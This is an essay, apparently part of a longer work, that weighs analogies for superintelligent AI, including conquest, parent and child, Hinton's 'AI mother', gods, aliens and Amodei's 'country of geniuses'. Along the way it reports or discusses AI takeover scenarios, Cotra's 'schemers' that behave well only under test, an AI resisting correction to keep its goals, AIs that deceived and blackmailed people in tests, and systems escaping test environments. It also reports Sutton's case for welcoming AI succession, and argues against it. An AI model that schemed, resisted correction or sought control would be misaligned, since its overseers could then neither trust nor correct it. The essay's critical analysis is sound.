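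An Aztec who listed every way to lose a war would have left out gunpowder, and his list would have looked complete to him. Likewise, if people can't think of a way an AI could defeat humanity, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

The comparison overstates the role of guns in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Cortés had only a few cannons when he landed and 16 at the final siege, with limited gunpowder. Steel swords, armour and horses probably mattered more, but none of them would have been enough without his Indigenous allies. Spanish weapons were also no longer a surprise by 1521, when the Aztecs had been fighting the Spanish for about a year. The Aztecs lost to an enormous army after a siege of almost three months.

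Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to show that the stronger side can have technology the weaker side couldn't imagine, while Kokotajlo uses them to show that the stronger side can win without it. The historical evidence better supports Kokotajlo. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about AI, since a superintelligence might invent far stranger things than a cannon, but the evidence for that has to come from what such a machine could discover, not from the fall of Tenochtitlan.

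Other writers use conquest mainly for atmosphere. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* describes the ships of AI approaching our shores and quotes a 2024 book by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, in which AI arrives like the conquistadors and sets off whispers of "excitement and of mistrust". Like the gorilla comparison, this image leaves out that people build the AI themselves, as if an Aztec shipyard had built the Spanish fleet because it expected to profit from it.

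### Countries that regained independence

AI Impacts uses colonial history as a counterexample to the second species argument. Powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. If this is the right comparison, humans might lose control to AI and later regain it, and a temporary loss would not count as an existential catastrophe.

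The counterexample shows that a gap in power does not always lead to extinction. It is a weaker reason to expect recovery, partly because it counts a country's independence as recovery even if the original society never regained power. Mexico became independent in 1821, three hundred years after Tenochtitlan fell, but the Aztec empire did not return, and much of the new country's elite was descended from Spanish settlers. Australia also became independent, but its Aboriginal peoples remained a small minority and did not regain power. *Precedents for the unprecedented* chooses Australia as an analogy for superintelligence because settlers took the land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible.

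India is a better example for the optimist, because Indians regained control of their country. But this depended on several facts about human societies. Britain governed several hundred million people with few officials, so it needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could withdraw their cooperation. Indians could learn anything the British knew, and many leaders of the independence movement had trained as lawyers in London. Two world wars had left Britain short of money. British voters could also feel ashamed or tired of the empire and elect a government that was willing to leave.

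An AI might not share these weaknesses. If machines could do all the work, a strike by humans would have no effect. People might be unable to learn what a superintelligence knew. Copies of one system might not fight ruinous wars against each other. Whether an AI would feel shame depends on what its developers managed to make it care about.

Not all of these differences need apply, particularly early on. AI systems that still needed people to build chips and run power stations would be in something like Britain's position in India, and people who understood the systems could still take back control. The optimist's comparison is therefore strongest while both conditions hold. The Neanderthals illustrate the danger of waiting too long, because a group must stay large enough to recover. India had more than 300 million people when it became independent, while the Neanderthals may never have numbered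 more than a few tens of thousands.

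## AI as our child, and humans as the child of AI

Comparing humans and AI to parents and children reflects the fact that one made the other, which is missing from comparisons to gorillas and humans or to the Aztecs and the Spanish. People use the family comparison in two opposite ways. Some describe AI as a child that people teach and might one day leave the world to. Others describe humanity as the child and AI as a far more capable adult that either looks after it or takes advantage of it. People are in charge in the first version, at least to begin with, but not in the second.

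### Turing's child machine

Turing compared a machine to a child in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that speed would need about fifty years to write an adult mind, even if they never threw anything away. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and then educating it.

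Turing hoped that a child's mind would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages. A teacher would train a child machine with signals for reward and punishment, which would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. He thought it would also need instructions in some kind of language, because rewards alone teach too slowly. He had taught a child machine of his own a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

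Turing's comparison is only about method, and he didn't claim that anyone should love the machine or leave it an inheritance. He noted that the teaching would have to differ from a child's, since a machine without legs can't go out to fill the coal scuttle. He also remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, which is still true of AI developers. Parents can't see inside their children's heads either, but they have been children themselves, and developers have no comparable experience to draw on.

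### Mind children

By the 1980s some researchers used "child" to mean an heir. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would benefit from intelligent machines for a while. The machines would then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". This prospect did not upset him. He also described how people could join the machines by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer piece by piece.

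Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a 1994 essay for Scientific American titled *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* His answer was yes, "but they will be our children". His argument starts from the limits of the human body. He cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggesting that people store about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone storing information for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would accumulate about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky expected people to replace parts of their brains with something better, so some of his "children" would be rebuilt humans. That makes the future he described easier to accept than one in which humans simply disappear.

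Someone who calls an AI our child may mean that we can teach it, that we owe it care, or that it may rightly take our place. Each of these claims needs separate support. Experiments can help to show whether people can teach an AI good behaviour, since that depends on how training works.

Whether people who create an AI owe it care depends on whether it can suffer or have its life go well. The ability to learn is not enough, since a spellchecker can learn and nobody owes it anything. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that people who create an AI that can suffer or have its life go well would owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents do their children, because they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character. Geoffrey Hinton has also wondered whether increasingly intelligent machines might deserve rights, according to IBTimes UK's *AI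 Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

Even if we teach AI and owe it care, as parents do with their children, it doesn't follow that AI may rightly replace us. Parents don't owe their children the family home while the parents still live there. Children usually inherit because their parents have died, and the human species continues afterwards.

### Sutton's case for succession

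Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), thinks AI or AI-augmented people will inevitably take over from humans and that people can welcome this. He gave a four-step argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. First, no single body governs humanity or could get everyone to agree on what should happen. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He added that we can choose to regard the machines as offspring and take pride in them, or decide that they are not us and be horrified.

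His last step infers control from intelligence, as in the second species argument, so it has the same weaknesses. More importantly, showing that something will happen doesn't show that it will be good. Death is inevitable too, and people still spend a great deal on medicine to delay it. How people choose to regard the machines also won't change what the machines do. If they turn out cruel or empty, taking pride in them would be a mistake.

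Soares had answered the general view, though not Sutton in particular, in his 2023 essay *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*. He would be happy with a future full of strange minds, human or not, having fun in ways he couldn't understand. But he expects AI built with anything like present methods to produce a future without fun or wonder. The wish for very different creatures to flourish is itself a human value, and he sees no reason for an AI to have it by default.

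This is a strong reply because someone can make it while accepting most of what makes succession attractive. Human parents can count on their children to have human emotions, but developers who want an heir worth having must instill its values themselves. Sutton's defenders could answer that language models inherit a good deal of human culture, but the models may have the ideas without the values, as the argument over evolution and training showed.

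Sutton's first step also weakens his conclusion. If nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, nobody has the authority to give the world away on its behalf, just as a father can leave his children his own farm but not his neighbours' farms.

### Training as upbringing

Some AI developers compare their work to raising a child. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a long document, which it calls a constitution, about the character and values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the document reads rather like a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Time that month that it was like discovering your six-year-old is a genius. She said a parent has to be honest with such a child, because the child will see through anything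 else.

Hinton has used the comparison with a child to criticise how companies choose training data. In Zhao's (2025) interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he complained that developers train models on nearly everything they can get, which would include the diaries of serial killers. He wouldn't teach a child to read from those diaries, or let the child see them before it had a strong moral sense. He thinks choosing the text more carefully would make AI less dangerous but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

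Training and upbringing have a lot in common. Children and AI systems both learn more from examples and reactions than from explicit rules, and both can learn lessons that nobody meant to teach. A child whose parents punish every confession may learn to hide things better, and an AI system can learn the same from a badly chosen reward. Parents allow a child more independence as the child earns it, and Anthropic says it intends to do the same with Claude.

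However, a child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as many. Children also learn by testing things for themselves, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik has long stressed. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses the story of a "digital child", a golem and a pot of stone soup to explain what AI still can't do. AI systems that learn by trial and error have narrowed this difference, but they start from what people have already written.

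Developers can test an AI system and undo a change that went wrong, whereas parents can raise each child only once. But a developer's mistake is repeated in every copy of the system, while a parent's mistake usually produces one difficult adult among many ordinary ones.

The most important difference between raising a child and training an AI is the kind of mind being taught. In 2008, Yudkowsky called the idea that a loving upbringing would make an AI loving the "detached lever fallacy". A lever broken off one ship's control panel shouldn't be expected to work on another ship, because its effect depended on the machinery behind the panel. Similarly, parents' kindness affects children as it does because evolution gave them brains that respond to it, and it might do nothing to a different kind of mind. Even in humans, its effect is weaker than most parents think. Twin studies generally find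 that growing up in the same family does little to make adults' personalities alike.

Anthropic doesn't rely on kindness alone. Training, unlike rearing a tiger cub, changes the system directly. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection to Anthropic's methods, but also makes them less like raising a child. Unlike a parent, Anthropic also sells Claude's work from the first day. When Anthropic compares Claude to an employee in its constitution, it points out that Claude can't quit and doesn't get paid.

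### An eight-year-old hires an adult

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Cotra compares humans to an eight-year-old whose parents have left them a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult and must hire one to run the company, look after the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child lives and when they go to the dentist. The child can't see references or a record of past work, so they must choose using interviews and trials they design.

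Because you are so rich, many people apply. Cotra sorts them into saints, who want what is good for you in the long run; sycophants, who want to please you now or follow your instructions to the letter; and schemers, who want the money and power for themselves. All three have good reason to do well in the trial. If you ask applicants to explain their business plans, you will pick someone whose plan makes sense to an eight-year-old, and if you watch them work for a week, the schemers will behave. You may have nothing left by the time you are old enough to notice the mistake.

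In this story the child stands for the people who train an AI, and hiring stands for training. Developers mostly reward a system's visible behavior, just as the child judges applicants by theirs. Passing a test is very little evidence that a candidate is the right one if the wrong candidates pass just as easily.

Suppose a third of the applicants are saints. If the others pass a test as often as saints do, a third of those who pass will be saints, however many tests of that kind the child gives. If the others pass only half as often, the odds that an applicant is a saint start at 1 to 2 and double with each test the applicant passes. After five tests they are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. This works only if the tests are independent, and they aren't if a schemer has realised what the child is looking for, because that schemer will pass all five.

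The child in Cotra's story has an unusually hard job because it must hire someone far more capable than itself and hand over everything at once, without help. AI developers begin with weaker systems and can use systems they have tested to check new ones. They can also study the numbers inside a system, which is a little like seeing an applicant's thoughts, although researchers still understand only part of what they find. And they could wait to hand over control until a system had worked for them for years. People who find the story too gloomy usually think developers will have these advantages, while those who find it apt think companies will hand over control quickly because doing so is profitable.

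The applicants in the story also arrive with their motives already formed. Cotra defends this by describing training as a search through a huge number of possible systems for one that performs well. But training also changes the system being trained, and an employer who could change applicants in the same way might turn some sycophants into saints. The child would still have to judge whether this had worked, which is hard when the applicants are more capable than the child.

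### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton compared humans to children twice in an August 2025 talk at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his warning that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. Hinton then proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", and said that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The adult is much cleverer than the child in both comparisons, but the outcomes differ because the mother cares about the baby, while the adult with the candy may only want something from the three-year-old.

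Hinton expects capable AI agents to adopt two instrumental goals, staying alive and getting more control, and to be clever enough to get around any attempt to keep them submissive. If he is right, people can't stop a superintelligence that wants to take over, so their only option is to build one that doesn't. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

Hinton explained his reasoning more fully to Zhao that December. He said a huge amount of evolution went into making mothers respond to babies. A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He argued that an AI mother could rewrite its own code but wouldn't remove its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because that would be bad for the baby. If one AI mother did turn against people, he said,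 only the other AI mothers could control it. Hinton had held this view for only a few months, and he thought anyone very confident about how things would turn out, good or bad, was crazy.

The argument about rewriting code is the best part of the proposal, but it applies equally to bad goals. An agent has a reason to keep its goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. That would keep a good AI mother from drifting, but it would also lead one with slightly wrong instincts to resist correction. Developers would therefore have to get the instincts right before the system became powerful, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares have long described.

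Hinton has kept to the idea of AI as a mother. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report from the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, contrasts his AI mother with the obedient assistant most companies are trying to build. He told The Telegraph at the same festival that people would be "toast" unless AI really cared about them. By then, more than a year after his talk in Las Vegas, researchers still had no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first, as IBTimes UK points out.

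### Ministers, advisers and cats

Before Hinton's talk, LeCun had suggested another model of control, that of leaders and their staff. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, quotes LeCun as saying that political, business and military leaders have staff who are "often smarter individually or collectively". For example, an elected minister who never studied economics can overrule a department full of economists, and they will carry out the decision.

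LeCun's example of a minister and her advisers refutes Hinton's claim in Las Vegas that he had the only example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. But in December Hinton described his cases as *much* less intelligent things controlling *much* more intelligent things. LeCun's example doesn't affect this narrower claim, because a minister and her advisers are all human, and the difference in intelligence between them is small compared with that between a baby and its mother.

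The comparison with a minister and her economists is still useful because it shows how someone can control more expert advisers who feel no love for her. Economists obey a minister they dislike because the law gives her the decision, because she can have them moved or dismissed, and because their colleagues would notice if they refused. Many also believe that elected officials should decide. Even so, the advisers choose which options she sees and how they describe them, so she has less control than the law gives her. A superintelligence would be harder to control in these ways. People would struggle to notice when it was misleading them, and could hardly dismiss it if it ran the power stations. But while AI systems are only somewhat more capable than the people who use them, the relationship between a minister and her advisers seems a better guide than the one between a parent and a child.

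Cats are a better counterexample to Hinton's narrower claim, because they can influence a much more intelligent animal. Karen McComb and her colleagues reported in 2009 that some cats add a high-pitched cry to their purr when they want food. People who listened to recordings found these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they had never owned a cat. The researchers suggested that the cry works because it resembles a baby's. If so, the cat is using an instinct that evolved for children, and Hinton's example of a mother and baby still explains most of the cat's influence. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun made a similar point in his reply to Hinton, saying that parental instincts also lead people to protect helpless or cute animals, including some they would otherwise eat.

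But the owner is in charge, and decides whether the cat has kittens, where it lives and when the vet puts it down.

### How far a baby controls its mother

A baby's control over its mother is limited in much the same way. It influences her through what she wants for it, and she decides what that is. It can make her feed it, carry it and get up in the night, but it can't decide whether she goes back to work, moves to another country or has another child. Many parents hear their baby cry and choose not to respond for a while, so that it learns to sleep.

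In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed why we should expect even a devoted mother and her child to disagree. Suppose that more milk gives a child a benefit B but deprives its future siblings of a benefit C. The mother is equally related to all her children, so natural selection favours mothers who keep feeding while B is greater than C. The child shares only about half of its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours children who give their siblings' loss half the weight of their own gain and keep demanding milk while B is greater than C/2. When B is between C/2 and C, the child demands milk that the mother does better to refuse. Trivers used this to explain the conflict over weaning, which the mother usually wins in the end.

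Hinton also told Zhao that mothers want the best even for a child who will never be as clever as they are, and Zhao took this to mean that their care is unconditional. But the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mother Nature* (1999) and *Mothers and Others* (2009) that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, especially on how much help she can expect. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, poor mothers left enormous numbers of babies at foundling hospitals, where a great many died. Hrdy thinks mothers have always had to weigh a new baby against their older children and their own survival, and she doesn't think the women who left their babies lacked maternal feelings.

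This varies among primates. Chimpanzee and gorilla mothers carry a new baby almost constantly for months and very rarely abandon it. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, rely on fathers and older siblings to carry the young, and mothers who lack helpers sometimes abandon their newborns. Hrdy argues that humans are like them in this respect, because our ancestors also raised children with a lot of help. Human mothers seldom abandon a baby once they have nursed and held it for some days, so the bond grows through contact after birth.

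A defender of Hinton could reply that developers needn't copy the conditions on a mother's care. They could aim for an AI that cares about people whatever happens, including when supporting them takes a lot of resources. That would be a better design than a real mother, but real mothers would then no longer be evidence that the design can work. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape mammalian mothers, whose genes depended on their babies' survival, and it still produced care with exceptions.

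Parental instinct can also respond to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its size. Nick Davies and his colleagues found in 1998 that a single cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of warblers, and the foster parents bring it as much food as they would bring a brood of their own. They are responding to signals that normally come from their own chicks. Similarly, an AI trained to stop people from showing distress might learn to stop the crying, perhaps with drugs, without addressing its cause. Building maternal instincts into AI would therefore leave most of the alignment problem unsolved, because someone would still have to make the AI care about the baby rather than the signs that the baby is content.

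### Objections to the AI mother

Paul Thagard, a philosopher who studies how minds work, objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that machines don't have (summarised in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). He argues that a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it would act when its incentives changed. In Hesse's terms, the target of the analogy (AI) lacks a cause that is essential in the source (the human mother).

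I think Thagard is right about the analogy, but his objection doesn't show that a caring machine is impossible. Aeroplanes fly without feathers, and an AI might likewise protect people without feeling anything. Whether it has feelings matters little for people's safety as long as it protects them reliably. But engineers could test wings in wind tunnels and on test flights, and nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI would still care about people once it no longer needed them.

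Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University and an old friend of Hinton's, objects to the goal. She told CNN the day after his talk that he had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she said that no human should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. Part of the disagreement is about facts. At the same conference a year later, Li said that "AI is a tool", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng criticised the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton, on the same occasion, pointed to AI systems that had recently escaped from the closed environments where companies were testing them.

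If AI remains a tool, nobody needs it to be a mother, and Li is right. If it becomes much more capable than people, Hinton can answer that dignity won't help anyone who can't defend it. But Li has still identified a drawback, which is that people will have given up the final say over their own lives even if the plan works.

LeCun's reply was friendlier, calling the proposal a simplified version of his own plan, in which AI systems can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The two guardrails he thinks most important are submission to humans and empathy. Hinton had just said that submission won't work, so the two men disagree on this point, although TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports the reply as agreement. A mother pulls a toddler away from a hot stove even if the child objects, but a system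 whose first duty is to submit would have to let the child touch it. LeCun would need to say which guardrail takes priority when the two conflict, and Hinton would need to say how often an AI mother may overrule adults who think they know what they are doing.

At the 2025 conference, Emmett Shear, who was briefly the interim head of OpenAI, suggested that people build collaborative relationships with AI, as neither its masters nor its children, and stop trying to instil human values in it. But people would need to have something to offer in such a relationship, as in the earlier argument about trade.

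Other critics object that the proposal relies on a stereotype. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) described it as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". Boran calls the proposal sexist in effect, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. Hinton instead sees sexism in how technology executives think about AI. He told Zhao that they imagine it as a brilliant assistant, "probably female", who does the work while they take the credit, and he called the wish to stay in charge "a sort of classic male view of the world".

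The evidence supports Boran on one point. In *Father Time* (2024), Hrdy describes how men's hormones and brains also change when they spend a lot of time looking after babies. Hinton could speak of parental rather than maternal instincts without weakening his argument. That change would not answer Boran's other complaint, that the proposal replaces governance and accountability with a picture of a selfless carer. She quotes Hinton's line that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton sees this as an advantage, since he thinks nobody will be able to fire a superintelligence anyway. But dismissal is one of the main ways people correct those who have power over them. A baby with a bad mother depends on other adults to step in, and in Hinton's plan only other AIs could do so.

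### Babies grow up

A baby's dependence is temporary, and good parents try to raise a child who can eventually manage without them. Most people would think something had gone badly wrong if a mother kept her son helpless at forty so that she could go on caring for him. But humans might never become the equals of a far more capable AI, which could look after them forever.

E. M. Forster imagined something close to this in *The Machine Stops* (1909), a story that Christian (2025) uses to open an essay on machines that care for people. Forster's characters live alone in small underground rooms, where a Machine provides food, sleep, conversation and a book of instructions for every need. According to the book, the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". People are comfortable and rarely complain, but they have forgotten how to do anything for themselves, and when the Machine breaks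 down they die.

Hinton's AI mother would want people to thrive, so it might avoid making them so helpless. It could teach them, leave some decisions to them and let them make mistakes, as good parents do. But the AI would still decide whether people ever got control back.

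## AI as god, alien or genius

An AI mother that looked after people forever and never had to answer to them would resemble a god more than a parent. Some people who warn about AI compare it to a god or a demon, while others compare it to aliens or a country full of geniuses. All of these are superhuman, but they differ in how much people could do about them. Believers can obey a god or pray to it, and a magician can try to contain a demon. A government could negotiate with aliens if it found out what they wanted, and employers already manage geniuses.

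### Gods and demons

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies, wrote an essay for the Financial Times about the race to build "God-like AI". He meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* reported Hogarth's fear that it would be a force beyond our control. According to Time's *Ian Hogarth*, the essay went viral, and two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI safety taskforce.

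The scholar of religion Randall Reed lists three traits that people carry over from God to AI: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Hogarth's machine needs none of these traits, since it would be far more capable than people but still limited. This matters for control because nobody can resist an all-powerful being. In Genesis, Abraham persuades God to lower the number of good people needed to save Sodom from fifty to ten, but God could have refused at any point. An AI that needs electricity and chips is in a weaker position. Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because even a very clever AI would have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to finish.

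Hogarth's essay discussed an "island", a sealed and heavily guarded site where all work on such systems would stay until someone had proved them safe. Under this plan, people would contain AI like a demon rather than obey it like a god.

In October 2014, Elon Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was perhaps our biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to summoning a demon (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, quotes the rest of the comparison. In the stories, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out".

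Unlike the gorilla comparison, the demon comparison includes the fact that people create AI on purpose and expect to gain from it. But stories about summoning demons are poor evidence of how often containment fails, because a story in which the demon stays contained would be dull and few people would repeat it. A demon is also wicked before anyone summons it. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld prefers the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom means no harm and keeps fetching water as instructed. Her comparison is closer to Russell's worry about machines that pursue exactly the goal people give them.

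Musk concluded that governments should oversee AI. He then co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. Someone who thought containment always fails probably wouldn't do this, unless they expected others to summon the demon anyway. Listeners can't infer from the comparison alone which policy the speaker wants.

Religious language is also easy for critics to attack. Omaar (2023), a policy analyst, opened a statement to a United States Senate forum with a section on fears about "God-like AI", and traced most doomsday scenarios to the idea. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that some people think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and that their language caused a backlash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that this label lowers people's status without answering their arguments. Amodei may be right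 about the backlash, but Mowshowitz is right that a claim can be true even if the person making it sounds religious.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

People also use religious language about AI to express gratitude and trust. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler searched Twitter for that phrase and found 181 tweets posted between September 2014 and October 2019. "The algorithm" was usually a program that recommends videos or assigns passengers to drivers. Singler sorted the tweets by hand into seven types, and 19 tweets fitted more than one type.

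| Subject of the tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| Being blessed in general | 54 |
| Work through an app, such as driving | 33 |
| How well something the user posted did | 31 |
| Good or bad recommendations | 19 |
| Explicitly religious language | 15 |
| Complaints | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

The most popular tweet came from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, in March 2018. He had overheard a driver for the taxi app Lyft say that his day had been great because he had "been blessed by the algorithm". Coleman had an eerie feeling that people might start to describe their days this way. Lyft's drivers can't see how the app assigns passengers, and Singler thinks this may encourage them to feel that something is choosing them.

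Singler also looked at how people thought they could win the algorithm's favour. The methods they mentioned included money, luck, prayer and virtue, all familiar ways of seeking favour from gods. In the earliest tweet, a user predicted that the algorithm would bless a chewing-gum brand's posts because the brand had money. Another user, probably joking, wrote of putting "our faith in its wise determinations".

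Over the same period Singler found only seven tweets with the phrase "cursed by the algorithm". Tweets with "blessed" were 26 times as common, but this ratio is a poor measure of gratitude against resentment, because a search for "blessed" mostly finds people who are pleased, and unlucky users may have complained in other words. Singler acknowledges that "blessed by the algorithm" is a rare phrase and doesn't claim that it is spreading, but she argues that jokes and metaphors can feed into real beliefs. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, similarly thinks the phrase gives AI a "quasi-magical character". The tweets show that people can call AI a god without meaning it as a warning, but there are far too few of them to show how most people feel.

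The program that assigns rides to Lyft's drivers is far from superintelligent. It seems godlike to a driver because it affects his income and he can neither inspect it nor challenge its decisions, though Lyft's engineers can do both. Describing its effects as a blessing draws attention away from the engineers, whom a driver or a regulator could ask to explain the program.

Some people hope for a real machine god. Singler describes the Turing Church, a movement that wants to build gods with technology and raise the dead. Romero (2023), in *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, finds similar hopes among AI researchers and quotes Sam Altman's 2015 suggestion that machine intelligence might let us "live forever in computers". Others have imagined an AI running the world but rejected the comparison to a god. Mitchell Howe, who wrote about such a system in 2002, said it would want no worship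 and would take orders from mortals. Alignment researchers are trying to work out how to ensure that such a system would keep taking orders.

### An email from aliens

Ngo borrowed the message from space from Russell's *Human Compatible*, where it is an exchange of emails. Time's *Stuart Russell* retells it. A superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office." The joke is about our failure to prepare, so it works whatever the aliens want.

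The alien comparison is a worse guide to control. People decide whether to build AI and can test it in stages, whereas the aliens will come whatever people do and will be powerful from the day they land. Someone who takes the comparison too literally may think the date of AI's arrival is fixed and forget that people could slow down or stop its development.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses "alien" differently, to describe a kind of mind rather than where it comes from. In *Nexus* (2024), he suggests that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence" because these systems make decisions and produce ideas in ways foreign to us. People can't bargain sensibly with such a mind until they know its goals.

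Barnett, who asked why Cotra chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, thinks the comparison to aliens is wrong too. Developers train AI systems on human writing and shape them for jobs that people already do. He expects that these systems, unlike aliens, will develop within human society and share most of our concepts, and that people will keep inspecting them and choosing between them.

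The usual reply is that a system can talk like a person without wanting what a person wants. Yudkowsky compares a chatbot's friendly manner to a character played by an unseen actress. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met, stranger than an octopus, which shares our need to find food and a mate.

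There is good evidence that AI can behave in familiar ways while working in unfamiliar ones. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees the change, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that such programs respond consistently to real patterns that people can't see. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a version of the language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

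These findings concern the methods AI uses, but the dispute is about its aims. A pocket calculator also adds in an unfamiliar way, and that doesn't make it dangerous. Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. If so, Barnett is largely right that AI isn't alien. But the same text includes tyrants, swindlers and many stories about machines that rebel, and Amodei worries that a model could learn from those stories how an AI is expected to behave. Human motives would not be enough to make a very powerful AI safe, since people with such motives have started wars.

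### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei's own comparison is the most human of the three. *Machines of Loving Grace* sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy of the system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks, using a computer as a remote employee would. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

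In his 2026 essay he asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears around 2027, and that they think ten times as fast as we do. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile. If it followed orders, terrorists might hire some of the geniuses as mercenaries. A dictator or a company might own the whole country. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people elsewhere out of work, and the speed of change could unintentionally destabilise societies. Of these dangers, only the hostile country involves people losing control to the AI itself. Comparing AI to a country of geniuses is more useful than comparing it to a god, because it separates dangers that need different remedies.

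Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Lacking bodies wouldn't stop it, he argues, because it could operate robots, and people already act on behalf of others they have never met. He doubts the common view that a trained AI could no more rebel than a robot vacuum could, since AI systems have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. He also doubts the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power, because he thinks people have mistaken a vague argument for proof.

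Governments have managed geniuses before. During the Second World War, the United States employed many of the world's best physicists to build the atomic bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed the physicist Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The government used it anyway, and none of the signers tried to seize it. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the design to the Soviet Union.

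Fuchs was one man among thousands, but fifty million AI workers might be copies of a single system, so if one copy was disloyal, the rest could well be too. They would also have no families or careers to lose. On the other hand, unlike a real country, they would have no land or army of their own, and they would run in a building that somebody else owns and can switch off. That safeguard would weaken as companies and ministries came to depend on their work.

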